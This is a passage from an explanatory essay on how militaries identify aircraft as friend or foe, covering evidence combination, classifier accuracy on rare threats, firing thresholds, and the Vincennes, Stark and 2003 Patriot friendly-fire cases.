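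The second table can greatly change the value of a clue. Suppose that a radar declares "type X" for 90% of real type X fighters and for 5% of other aircraft, and that type X makes up 60% of the enemy's aircraft and 30% of friendly ones. The radar then declares "type X" for 56% of enemy aircraft (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) and about 31% of friendly ones (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05). The declaration therefore multiplies the odds that the aircraft is an enemy by only about 1.8. If both sides flew type X in the same proportion, the declaration would not be evidence of allegiance.

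The 2009 edition had a chapter on ways to combine sources that depend on one another, so NATO clearly saw the danger of counting evidence twice. Bodenmüller's diagram also shows units exchanging probabilities for individual sources. This is safer than exchanging final labels, because a ship that receives only the label "hostile" can't tell whether it is based on evidence the ship has already counted.

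Someone must choose the probability at which "suspect" becomes "hostile", because sensor data cannot determine it. *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, by Stroscher and Schneider, describes a prototype, based on a draft of the standard, that gave the operator a recommendation and explained it. An explanation gives the operator a chance to notice that two of the reasons are the same, although crews do not always check what a machine recommends.

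### Evidence theory

A single probability does not distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. A crew may give a contact a 50% chance of being a bomber because it has strong evidence on both sides or because it has none. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory in the 1960s and 1970s that distinguishes these cases. It lets a source assign part of its support, called mass, to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. Each source's masses add up to 1, and any mass on the full set of possibilities represents ignorance.

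Suppose that a contact can only be a bomber, an airliner or a fighter. Its slow turns put a mass of 0.8 on "bomber or airliner" and leave 0.2 on the full set. A rough match with a flight plan puts 0.5 on "airliner" and leaves 0.5 on the full set. To combine them, Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other and gives each product to whatever the two sets have in common:

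- "airliner" gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5
- "bomber or airliner" gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4
- the full set gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

The output is a range for each possibility. The lower end, called belief, counts the mass that supports that possibility alone. The upper end, called plausibility, counts all the mass that doesn't rule it out. The airliner's range is 0.5 to 1. The bomber's is 0 to 0.5, because none of the mass specifically supports a bomber but half of it doesn't rule one out.

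When sources contradict each other, some products belong to pairs of sets with nothing in common. Dempster's rule discards those products and scales up the rest until they add up to 1. The mathematician Lotfi Zadeh showed that the result can be badly misleading. Suppose one camera gives 0.99 to "airliner" and 0.01 to "drone", and another gives 0.99 to "fighter" and 0.01 to "drone". The only overlap is "drone", with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 and scales the 0.0001 up to 1. The result is complete certainty that the object is a drone, even though each camera gave that only 0.01. Ronald Yager's alternative moves the conflicting mass to the full set, so "I don't know" gets 0.9999. This avoids false certainty but gives the crew little to act on.

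A commander who must decide whether to fire also needs a single probability, not a range. The usual conversion divides the mass on each set equally among its members, so 0.4 on "bomber or airliner" becomes 0.2 for each. This equal split is a prior, and a bad one here, because airliners vastly outnumber bombers in ordinary airspace. Evidence theory therefore needs a prior once someone has to act, although its supporters count doing without one as an advantage.

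### A test on bombers and airliners

In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) tried to repair these rules for use in a fighter's cockpit. Their software sorts objects into eight classes: air-to-air missile, bomber, airliner, civilian helicopter, military helicopter, multi-role fighter, small civilian aircraft and small drone. They found no suitable public data, so they simulated 500 flights of 20 seconds for each class and cut each flight into one-second pieces. For each piece, three trained classifiers estimated the object's type from its speed, acceleration, height, turn rate and the strength of its radar echo.

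The classifiers often confused bombers with airliners, and civilian helicopters with military ones, so the researchers added the answers "bomber or airliner" and "civilian or military helicopter". When sources disagree within one of these pairs, the new rule moves the conflicting mass to the pair. Dempster's rule would discard that mass, and Yager's would assign it to the full set of possible answers. The best single classifier identified the type correctly 81% of the time. Dempster's rule, applied across all three classifiers and over time, reached 85%, and the new rule reached 88%. The number of misclassified segments of bomber flights fell from 475 to 251.

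Part of that gain may come from how Bhutia and colleagues scored whole flights. They counted an answer as correct if the set with the most mass contained the true class, so "bomber or airliner" was correct for an airliner. They argue that a pilot is better off with an uncertain answer than a wrong one, which seems right, but this scoring doesn't measure how often the method can tell a bomber from an airliner.

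The simulated aircraft are also unrealistic. Airliners and bombers have the same speed range, 75 to 105 metres a second (roughly 146 to 204 knots), and the airliners can fly as high as 45,000 feet. Real airliners cruise at more than twice that speed. The simulated civilian helicopters can reach 200 metres a second, nearly twice as fast as the airliners. Real bombers and airliners resemble each other on radar, but data like these cannot show how much.

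Another program labelled each object hostile, non-hostile or suspicious, with 93% accuracy. It treats an object as attacking if it is approaching the fighter and pointing towards it. It then combines this with a threat level for the object's type, which is high for bombers, fighters and missiles, medium for military helicopters, small drones and both uncertain pairs, and low for civilian aircraft. An attacking object of medium threat meets the overlapping definitions of both hostile and suspicious. An airliner flying towards the fighter can therefore be labelled hostile if the software cannot tell it from a bomber, because that uncertainty raises its threat level from low to medium.

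The 93% is also weak evidence that the program can recognize intent in the ordinary sense. The researchers derived the correct answers from rules about type and geometry and gave the program type and geometry as inputs, so it mostly had to recover a rule they had written.

Their treatment of changing evidence is more promising. Applying Dempster's rule repeatedly makes the software's early results hard to change, and its accuracy in identifying intent fell to 85% when it combined the results from every second of a flight that way. The researchers' version measures how far each new result differs from the accumulated one and starts over when the difference is too large. A crew could likewise start its assessment over when an aircraft that has looked dangerous for five minutes turns away.

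### Trained classifiers and rare attackers

A trained classifier, like each of the three in that test, takes measurements or images and returns a score for every class on its list. During training, a computer adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels on thousands of examples, so nobody writes the rule that links inputs to scores. The classifier can learn combinations of features that no expert would think to write down, but also quirks of the examples that do not hold elsewhere. Some militaries now use language and image models in a similar way in selecting targets.

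*Review and Simulation-Based Analysis of Artificial Intelligence for Detection and Response* (Volkov, Brechka and colleagues, 2026) tested several classifiers for defending power stations, airfields and similar sites. Two of them combined data from radar, infrared sensors and satellite images to classify threats. A random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the answer, was right 90.4% of the time. XGBoost, which builds its trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it, was right 93.8% of the time. An image classifier scored 94.3% in standard weather and 86.7% in fog or rain. The researchers reported a 5.6% false alarm rate for the tree-based models.

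These figures come from simulation, and we can learn very little from them about rare events. If one track in 1,000 is hostile, a program that labels everything civilian is right 99.9% of the time and never finds an attacker. Overall accuracy mostly measures performance on whatever is common in the test. The false alarm rate is more useful. If it means that 5.6% of harmless objects set off an alarm, then 1,000 tracks that include one attacker produce about 56 false alarms. Even if the system never misses an attacker, fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

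A classifier's own score can mislead in the same way. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of hostile and civilian tracks gives a new track a 94% chance of being hostile. This score means that the evidence multiplies the odds of the track being hostile by about 16. If only one track in 1,000 is hostile in practice, the true probability is about 1.5%. An engineer can correct the score for this, but only with an estimate of how common hostile tracks really are.

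Testing for rare errors also takes far more data than these studies used. If a classifier's true error rate is r, its chance of getting n airliners right in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is 5% when r is about 3/n. So a perfect result on 100 airliners, roughly the number of airliner flights that Bhutia and colleagues set aside for testing, would show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the classifier would have to get about 30,000 airliners right in a row.

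Those airliners would also have to be realistic. A simulator produces only the problems its designers thought of, and they may not have thought of an airliner that loses its transponder, satellite position and radio at once. Volkov and colleagues trained their models on synthetic data and public image collections, including aerial photographs, which show aircraft from an angle that a missile battery on the ground never has. They state that their simulations did not measure the misidentification of civilian aircraft, and they call for operational tests.

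### Objects outside the training set

A classifier's list of classes can have gaps, just as a library of radar signatures can. The eight-class software above has no class for balloons, but if it had to classify one, its scores would still add up to 100%, and one of them might be high.

*Intelligent Known and Novel Aircraft Recognition* (Saeed, Atif and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to identify known types of aircraft in low-resolution overhead images and flag unfamiliar ones. The network learned from groups of three pictures, two showing the same type of aircraft and one showing another. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map, with pictures of the same type close together and those of different types far apart. A new picture that lands too far from every known type is classed as novel. Otherwise, it is assigned the most common type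 among its nearest neighbours. An operator can add a new type with only a few pictures and without retraining the network.

The method scored 0.936 out of 1 at separating known types from novel ones and 0.861 at naming the type. Both are F1 scores, which penalise false alarms as well as misses. Saeed and colleagues also found many wrong labels in the public image collection they started from, including Boeing 747s and 777s labelled as the C-40, a military transport. They had pilots and image analysts help clean the collection. Other teams had reported up to 99% accuracy on the original collection, but a classifier can reach such a figure partly by learning the mistakes if the test images contain them too.

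A classifier that recognises an object as unfamiliar can label it unknown instead of matching it to a known type. But the paper also mistakenly equates known types with friends and novel types with foes. A newly launched airliner or a restored wartime bomber at an air show is novel but harmless, and a well-documented enemy fighter is still dangerous. Treating novel types as foes also turns "unknown" into "hostile" without any evidence of a threat, which NATO's identity categories exist to prevent.

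### The firing threshold

How sure a defender must be depends on the loss each mistake would cause, not on any of the four methods. Let p be the probability that the track is hostile, C_f the loss from a false hostile and C_m the loss from a missed hostile. Assume for now that a shot always destroys its target, that an attacker left alone always succeeds, and that correct decisions cause no loss.

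If the crew fires, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_f. If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × C_m. Firing is the better choice only when

(1 − p) × C_f < p × C_m, which rearranges to p > C_f ÷ (C_f + C_m).

| Cost of a missed hostile, compared with a false hostile | Fire only if the probability of hostility exceeds |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 91% |
| The same | 50% |
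| 10 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 1% |

In the worked example, the first clue left the track 4.5% likely to be hostile. Firing on that clue alone makes sense only if failing to fire on a hostile track is more than about 21 times as bad as firing on a harmless one. Suppose the crew counts only lives, the airliner would carry 200 people and a missile hit on the ship would kill 40. Firing is then justified only if the probability that the track is hostile exceeds 200 ÷ 240, or 83%. Even two independent clues, which raise that probability to 69%, do not justify a shot.

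If a missed hostile would kill 100,000 people with a nuclear weapon, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. The prior must also fall, because nuclear attacks are far rarer than one track in 1,000. With a prior of one in a million, the same clue leaves a probability of about 0.005%, well short of the threshold. A commander who lowers the threshold but keeps the old prior will still get 4.5% from that one clue, treat it as more than enough, and end up shooting down airliners.

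Anyone who sets a threshold makes an assumption about how harmful a missed object is relative to a false alarm, even without stating it. Saeed and colleagues chose their cut-off with Youden's index, a common method that maximises the share of novel objects caught minus the share of known objects wrongly flagged. If "novel" meant "hostile", and one object in 1,000 was hostile, that cut-off would minimise the expected harm only if missing a hostile object were 999 times as harmful as a false alarm.

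The simplifying assumptions matter too. If the ship's decoys and close-in guns would stop three attackers in four, holding fire in the example above costs 10 lives on average instead of 40, and the threshold rises from 83% to 95%. Good last-ditch defences therefore protect airliners as well as ships. There is also an awkwardness that the formula hides: the crew will suffer the consequences of a missed hostile themselves, while strangers suffer those of a false one. Even a conscientious crew may set the threshold lower than the passengers would. (The law does not leave the matter to arithmetic either.)

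### The value of waiting

A crew can often wait for another clue before deciding whether to fire. Consider 1,000 tracks that the first clue has flagged during an alert, when the prior probability that a track is hostile is 1 in 20. About 714 are hostile and 286 are civilian. Suppose the two errors are equally bad, so that the threshold for firing is 50%. A crew that fires at once on every track shoots down all 286 civilian aircraft. If it waits for the second independent clue and fires only when that clue also flags the track, it shoots down about 6 civilian aircraft and lets 36 attackers through, which reduces the total errors from 286 to 42.

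Waiting for the second clue is also risky, because some attackers will strike before it arrives. In this example, waiting is the better choice unless more than about 36% of attackers would strike during the delay. That share is close to zero for a slow aircraft at long range and close to 100% for a missile a few seconds away.

A clue is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. If the threshold is 83% and a crew is at 4.5%, one more clue that could raise that only to 69% is no help unless there would be time for another after it. For a crew just below or just above the threshold, almost any independent clue is worth having. Commanders can use this to decide which check to make first. A radio call that an airliner would probably answer is more useful than another sweep by the same radar, which is likely to repeat any error it made the first time.

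### The cost of holding fire

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The crew knew the jet was Iraqi, because an American AWACS had reported it as such and the frigate's own radar had followed it. But Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States, and its pilots regularly flew down the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran. Those flights had not ended in attacks on American warships, so the prior probability that this one would attack the *Stark* was very low.

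The frigate's radio operators challenged the pilot only in the last minutes and got no answer. Nobody had set the ship's Phalanx gun to fire automatically, and a lookout saw the first missile just seconds before it struck. Iraq apologised and called the attack a mistake. The *Stark* is a clear case of a missed hostile, which happened because the crew misjudged the pilot's intentions even though they had correctly identified the aircraft as Iraqi.

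The captain may still have been right not to shoot the jet down as it approached, because on what the crew knew, the probability of an attack may have stayed below any sensible firing threshold until very late. The threshold formula also works for any precaution if C_f stands for the harm done by taking it needlessly. Calling the pilot earlier, readying the decoys and turning the ship to give its gun a clear field of fire would have done almost no harm, so even a very small chance of attack justified them. The Navy's investigators faulted the captain and his officers largely for failing to prepare.

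A Swedish pilot faced a similar choice over Poland on 20 November 2026, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine. Meier (2026), in *Swedish Gripen cleared to shoot down Russian missile over Poland*, reports that the pilot tried to intercept an object that commanders had provisionally identified as a Kh-101 cruise missile. NATO's air operations centre in Uedem, Germany, had authorised pilots to fire once they met certain conditions for identification. Bad weather prevented him from identifying the object by eye or with his Gripen fighter's cameras, and he did not fire. The Kyiv Independent's *Swedish Gripen pilot unable to shoot down suspected Russian missile over Poland* adds that Polish forces tracked 11 potentially threatening objects that day, three of which crossed the border.

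Poland had stopped requiring visual identification seven weeks earlier, and according to Meier the new procedures also covered allied aircraft. The pilot still had to meet the other requirements. There was plenty of evidence from outside the cockpit. UA.News' *A Swedish Gripen was authorized to shoot down a Russian missile* reports that the Polish military knew the launch sites, numbers and flight paths of the missiles and drones, and was receiving Ukrainian tracking data. The prior probability that the object was hostile was also high, because a mass attack was under way in neighbouring Ukraine. A Bayesian calculation might well have put the object above the firing threshold, but the pilot had to meet a fixed condition and could not.

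All three objects fell in south-eastern Poland without injuring anyone. That outcome does not show that holding fire was right, because a cruise missile could have hit a town. Firing also carried risks, including falling debris, a stray missile and the chance that the object was something else. Polish officials first announced that two missiles and one drone had fallen, then corrected this to one cruise missile and two jet-powered drones. They had misidentified one object even with wreckage on the ground, though this error would not have affected the decision whether to fire.

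## Iran Air Flight 655: a wrong identity from correct data

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 climbing out of Bandar Abbas in southern Iran on its way to Dubai. All 290 people on board died, including 65 children. The cruiser's Aegis system had tracked the airliner from take-off and correctly recorded its height, speed and transponder code, but the crew told their captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship.

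Rear Admiral William Fogarty investigated the shootdown for US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, Fogarty (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's memories to reconstruct the encounter. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, held its own inquiry. Neither investigation had the airliner's flight recorders, which nobody recovered.

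### Why the crew expected an attack

US warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq War. After the attack on the *Stark*, the Navy told captains they did not have to wait to be shot at. In April 1988, Iranian fighters took off from Bandar Abbas during a day of fighting with American ships. In late June, Iran moved at least one F-14 there, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

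But Bandar Abbas was also a civil airport. Fogarty lists airline departures at six times on 3 July, whereas the F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day. A standing order in the Gulf still required crews to label every track that began in Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". The label treated an unidentified track as a presumed enemy, although NATO's identity categories keep the two separate, and it put the airliner under suspicion before anyone had evidence about it.

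That morning, Iranian gunboats fired on the cruiser's helicopter. The *Vincennes* and a frigate, the *Elmer Montgomery*, went after the boats and opened fire at 10:13 Iranian time. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule.

### Seven minutes

The ranges below are in nautical miles from the *Vincennes*, and the heights are those its system recorded.

| Time | Range | Height (feet) | Event |
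|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the airliner, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable and does not find the flight |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | The crew send the first warning |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | The supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14; one of the ship's guns jams |
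| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells the regional commander that it will fire at 20 miles; he agrees but wants a warning first |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Shortly after this, crew members report that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24:05 | About 12 | 12,370 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
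| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 | It hits the airliner |

About seven minutes passed between detection and impact, but Captain Will Rogers first heard of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision. Six seconds after Rogers turned the firing key, the airliner's pilot thanked his controller at Bandar Abbas and wished him good day.

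### What the ship recorded and what the crew reported

| | Ship's system | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| Height near launch | 12,000 to 13,000 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 380 to 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder | Civil code 6760 throughout | Military code 1100 and civil code 6675 |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about 3.4 miles from its centre | Off its route and moving to attack |

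The crew were right that the aircraft had been gaining speed, but any airliner gains speed after take-off. The figure of 7,800 feet matches the aircraft's height 33 seconds after the missile struck, as the wreckage fell. Fogarty concluded that at least one crew member had remembered this reading as the height before impact.

The errors soon reached the public in the first account by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside the air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares that account with Fogarty's findings.

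### How a military code reached the airliner's track

The supervisor made the mistake described earlier. He selected the airliner on his IFF control unit as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the area from which the unit accepted replies stayed near the airport as the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day were carrying radio signals unusually far over the water, so the unit could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Fogarty thought such an aircraft was the likely source of code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

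The main Aegis computer never attached that code to the airliner. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed air reports to the command team, recalled interrogating the aircraft again and getting only a civil reply. He still reported an F-14 to other ships, and another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain.

Several crew members also believed that the ship's signals-intelligence room had reported an F-14, but the operator there denied it. Fogarty thought the room probably had given the alert, while Crist considered the point secondary because the supervisor's announcement was authoritative enough by itself.

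### Scenario fulfilment

Fogarty could not tell from the tapes why men whose screens showed the aircraft climbing had reported it descending, so he asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new data to fit that belief. Expecting an attack can justify treating an aircraft as more likely to be hostile, but it does not justify reporting a climb as a descent.

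The coordinator seems to fit this description. He was sure he was watching an F-14, and he repeated his warnings whenever the internal voice circuit was free, shouting towards the end. His own console showed the aircraft climbing. The captain's air-warfare officer recalled that after Rogers ordered the crew to point a missile-guidance radar at the aircraft, it veered towards the *Elmer Montgomery*. But the console record shows that nobody completed the steps for assigning that radar until after Rogers had turned the key. An airliner could not normally have detected the radar anyway.

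The diagnosis is still weaker than its fame suggests. The specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and Fogarty's list of the circuits the ship recorded does not include the internal one, so the evidence for what the coordinator said comes from memory. Three other crew members supported his account of a descent, but Crowe doubted that they had reached it independently. The diagnosis is also easy to apply in hindsight to almost any mistake that fits what people expected.

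Fogarty raised the simpler possibility that the coordinator read out ranges that others took for altitudes, or that he swapped the two numbers himself. This would explain why, in Crist's account, the reported descent was 1,000 feet per mile. If the range in miles was read out as "eleven, ten, nine" and heard as thousands of feet, the aircraft would seem to descend at exactly that rate.

A reused track number might explain the misreported speed. The *Vincennes* first recorded the airliner as track 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from the frigate *Sides*, which was following the same aircraft. Three minutes later, a British destroyer used 4474 for a friendly warplane over the Gulf of Oman. An operator on the *Vincennes* called up the old number for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Fogarty ruled out a swap of tracks by the data link, but a person could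 still have asked for the wrong number. The operator's recorded slip makes this explanation possible, but it doesn't show that the people who misreported the speed made the same mistake.

These explanations are compatible. A misread number could have led the crew to falsely report that the aircraft was descending, and their conviction that it was an F-14 could have kept anyone from questioning the report.

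### Why nobody caught the mistake

The large screens in the ship's operations room showed a track's position, course and speed, but not its changing height. To tell a climb from a descent, an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small text display on his console. The airway appeared as a single line, so an airliner three miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide corridor could look as if it had strayed.

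The correct altitude was available to anyone who checked, so poor display design cannot be the whole explanation. Crist criticised the captain's air-warfare officer for passing on the report of a descent when a quick look at his console would have disproved it. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names a Commander Lustig as the officer faulted for not verifying what he told Rogers.

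The crew had little attention to spare for such checks during the gun battle. After a shell jammed in the forward gun, the ship turned hard at 30 knots so that the other gun could fire, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks. Rogers was watching the boats, which he considered the more immediate danger.

*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), a thesis available from The Black Vault, focuses on organisation and context rather than stress, the usual emphasis. The ship's watch arrangements give that approach considerable support. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-warfare officer to the seat beside him and put a less experienced man at the console that would normally coordinate air defence. The trusted officer also had to brief the regional commander by radio on both the boats and the aircraft. His replacement became largely a console operator, and the ship lost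 its second check on the air picture. In the last two minutes the replacement repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons. A colleague asked him more than 20 times to assign a guidance radar.

Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. Whether he could have waited longer depends on the weapon he feared. Fogarty found no record of an F-14 bombing a ship, and an F-14 would have had to come within two miles to do so. At 383 knots, flying from ten miles to two would have taken 75 seconds. But Rogers believed that an F-14 might carry Maverick missiles, which had a range of up to 13 miles. His own defensive missiles also became less effective inside ten miles, though checking the aircraft's height would have taken only seconds.

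On the *Sides*, two operators evaluated the track as an Iranian civil flight, and the captain judged it no threat, citing the lack of radar emissions and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, among other reasons. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in the gun battle. On the *Vincennes*, one officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the F-14 label stayed.

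The crew also had poor civil flight information. The Gulf command had first sent its ships airline timetables on 28 June, and the supervisor had to look up a late flight in a dark room and allow for a different time zone. ICAO found that the warships had no equipment for listening to civil air traffic control frequencies, on which the crew could have heard the pilot identify his flight in English. Iran disputed this, arguing that the *Vincennes* had a suitable radio. Fogarty says each ship had one VHF radio, tuned to the distress frequency, and that changing its preset frequencies could take more than an hour. A better display might have removed false evidence of a fighter, but only civil flight information could have positively identified the airliner.

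### The warnings

The *Vincennes* and *Sides* sent warnings on two distress frequencies, 243 megahertz for military aircraft and 121.5 megahertz for civil aircraft. Fogarty's timeline lists nine warnings, while ICAO counted eleven, seven of them on the military frequency.

| Time | Frequency | Sender | How the warning identified the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:19 | Military | *Vincennes* | "Unidentified Iranian aircraft" |
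| 10:20 | Civil | *Vincennes* | "Unknown aircraft" |
| 10:21 | Military | *Vincennes* | "Iranian fighter" |
| 10:21 | Civil | *Vincennes* | "Unidentified aircraft" |
| 10:22 | Military | *Vincennes* | "Iran aircraft fighter" |
| 10:22 | Civil | *Vincennes* | "Unknown aircraft" |
| 10:22 | Military | *Vincennes* | "Iranian F-14" |
| 10:23 | Civil | *Sides* | By transponder code and position relative to the *Vincennes* |
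| 10:24 | Military | *Vincennes* | By course and speed |

The airliner could not receive the warnings sent on the military frequency. None of those on the civil frequency used its call sign, and those from the *Vincennes* gave its ground speed, about 350 knots in one case, when the pilots' instruments would have shown about 300. ICAO suggested that the crew thought the calls were meant for an Iranian P-3 patrol aircraft. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centres. Without the cockpit recording, nobody can confirm either explanation.

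A few minutes earlier, the ship had challenged the P-3 by type, course and speed on both frequencies, and the plane's crew had replied that they would stay clear. Obeying a vague challenge could also be dangerous. On 8 June, a British Airways pilot followed an American warship's instruction to turn and nearly collided with another civil aircraft.

### The official verdict and its critics

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by any Navy personnel and judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. He said Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly near a gun battle. Crowe held Iran principally responsible and called the pilots' failure to monitor the distress frequency and answer "significantly negligent". That criticism is harsh, given Fogarty's finding that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. In a statement reproduced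 by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House blamed the war between Iran and Iraq.

Crowe also argued that the crew's errors were not critical. He wrote that without the F-14 label, the track would have remained "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. This reasoning treats a default label as evidence, so an airliner from Bandar Abbas is presumed a threat until shown to be harmless. Crist, however, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal, and Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's system.

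Iran called the shootdown reckless, and some analysts blamed Rogers for aggressively pursuing the gunboats. Fogarty recorded that the *Vincennes* entered Iranian waters during the fight, and Crowe acknowledged the entry on television in 1992. According to a covering memorandum to Fogarty's report, Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, withdrew the one administrative censure Crist had issued. The United States later paid compensation without admitting liability.

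### Changes to displays, procedures and training

Carlucci approved the report and sent it to the Navy for action. By early August, the Gulf command had issued a revised warning for ships to use, and Crist said he would correct the order that labelled every track from Iran an assumed enemy. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement.

Most of the other measures were recommendations, and approving them did not by itself change the consoles. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing height on the large screens and to find a way to make the IFF unit's reply area follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and to separate crucial information from the rest. He also wanted the senior air-warfare officers to confirm or reject any important report that arrived just before firing. Fogarty added that the officer advising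 the captain on air threats should not also have to act as a radio operator. He proposed that airliners climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf, since ships' crews were unlikely to see an aircraft at that height as a threat.

He also recommended that some drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners and transmit civil codes while close to the simulated attackers. The *Vincennes* had missed two Middle East exercises because the Navy sent it to the Gulf early. In a May exercise off the Philippines, its crew had faced 17 attacking aircraft among other traffic but had told friend from enemy mainly by encrypted IFF, which airliners do not carry.

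## When operators accept a wrong machine label

On 23 March 2003, three days into the US-led invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Patriot system had labelled each aircraft as an incoming missile.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. An operator makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong output, and an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no alert.

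### How a Tornado met the criteria for a missile

An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's signals, so a battery crew that sees one approaching has reason to think its own radar is the target. The Patriot's computer recognised these missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's board of inquiry, the criteria were "very broad" because they covered many missiles available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

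The Tornado met the criteria when it began its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The symbol on the battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. They interrogated the track by IFF, got no reply and fired, killing the pilot and navigator. They had about a minute to decide. If they had delayed, the board believed, the computer would probably have changed the label as the aircraft's path changed. (The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from the label to the aircraft's destruction at three minutes.)

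A crew that treated the missing IFF reply as separate evidence for the label would have counted it twice, because it was already one of the computer's criteria. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and the board found no firm evidence that it had replied to any interrogation during the mission. The battery could interrogate in encrypted Mode 4 but lacked the codes for Mode 1, the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The board considered the missing codes a contributory factor, although Mode 1 would have helped only if the transponder could still reply in that mode.

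The battery also had little information about other aircraft in the area. Some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Tornado's crew had followed the published speed and height for returning aircraft, but the planners had not taken the Patriots' locations into account.

US Central Command's investigators blamed the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that they found the battery had fired in self-defence under the existing rules. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes. It also criticised the crew's training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but did not focus on recognising false alarms.

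"Automation bias" is an awkward explanation for the Tornado's loss. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes between an operator who trusts a machine too much and an organisation whose procedures tell operators to trust it. The loss seems to fit the second description better, and telling a missile crew to be more sceptical would do little good if its orders still rewarded speed.

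### The F/A-18 and a missile that did not exist

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how Patriot crews kept their launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss so that the system could not fire by itself. On 2 April, the system showed a ballistic missile where there was none. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, but the system was still set to fire automatically, so it launched two missiles as soon as the launchers were ready. They hit Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18, which was flying nearby.

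The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* instead describes an operator who fired both missiles because the system had misidentified the jet. If Scharre is right, nobody decided to fire, because an order to get ready had the same effect on that battery as an order to shoot, even though US doctrine separates commit authority from engagement authority.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot crews in the war engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The panel counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage. The crews also engaged the two friendly aircraft, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gave the same figure and called it an unacceptable rate of friendly fire.

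The Patriots shot down two aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or one for every 20,500. Those two mistakes still made up nearly a fifth of the Patriots' engagements, because real missiles were rare.

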